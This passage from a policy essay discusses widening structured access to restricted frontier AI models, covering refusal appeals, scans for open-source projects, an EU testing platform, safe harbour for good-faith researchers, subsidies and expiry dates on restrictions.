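Companies have made less progress on explaining refusals and handling appeals, since nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI hears a refused applicant's complaint. If the companies published how many applications they refused and how many refusals they reversed, by country and size of organisation, the figures would show who is being left out and reveal few secrets.

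Glasswing's offer to open-source projects was an attempt to reserve places for them. The curl project received a useful scan but never got a login to the model. A scan may suit busy volunteers better than a login, because it takes less of their time and doesn't give more people a way to misuse the model. It wouldn't meet the needs of safety researchers, who have to question the model directly. Anthropic said in June that it would give both groups priority in later expansions of access.

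The European Commission and ENISA are working on a shared version of this idea, with a blueprint for structured access and a secure testing platform, which Techzine reports should be ready by the end of 2026. The platform could spare each agency from negotiating its own technical arrangements, but it would not help if the US government again forbade a company to share the model.

Researchers have also asked for a "safe harbour", a promise that a supplier won't sue or ban people who test its models in good faith. This would help those who already have an account and fear losing it, but not those who never got access. Because criminals would claim to be researchers, the promise needs conditions, such as reporting a jailbreak promptly and keeping it private until the supplier has had time to respond.

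Subsidies must be targeted to reach the people who need them. Glasswing's credits were open to launch partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, which could have paid for access themselves. Credits for small organisations would widen access more. But a grant to hire an engineer might protect a rural hospital more than credits would, since someone has to install the patches.

Expiry dates would make whoever imposed a restriction justify keeping it. The June executive order limits the government's early access to 30 days, and Hurel asks whether a review needs that long or whether it was just what the two sides could agree on. The export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days and ended through negotiation. Automatic expiry could be dangerous if the safeguards weren't ready, so a better rule might end a restriction on a fixed date unless the company or government could show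 that the model still added serious risk beyond what was already available. Suppliers sometimes relax their limits without a deadline, as Anthropic did when it let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, but ENISA's five-month wait shows why those left out may not want to rely on suppliers to do so.
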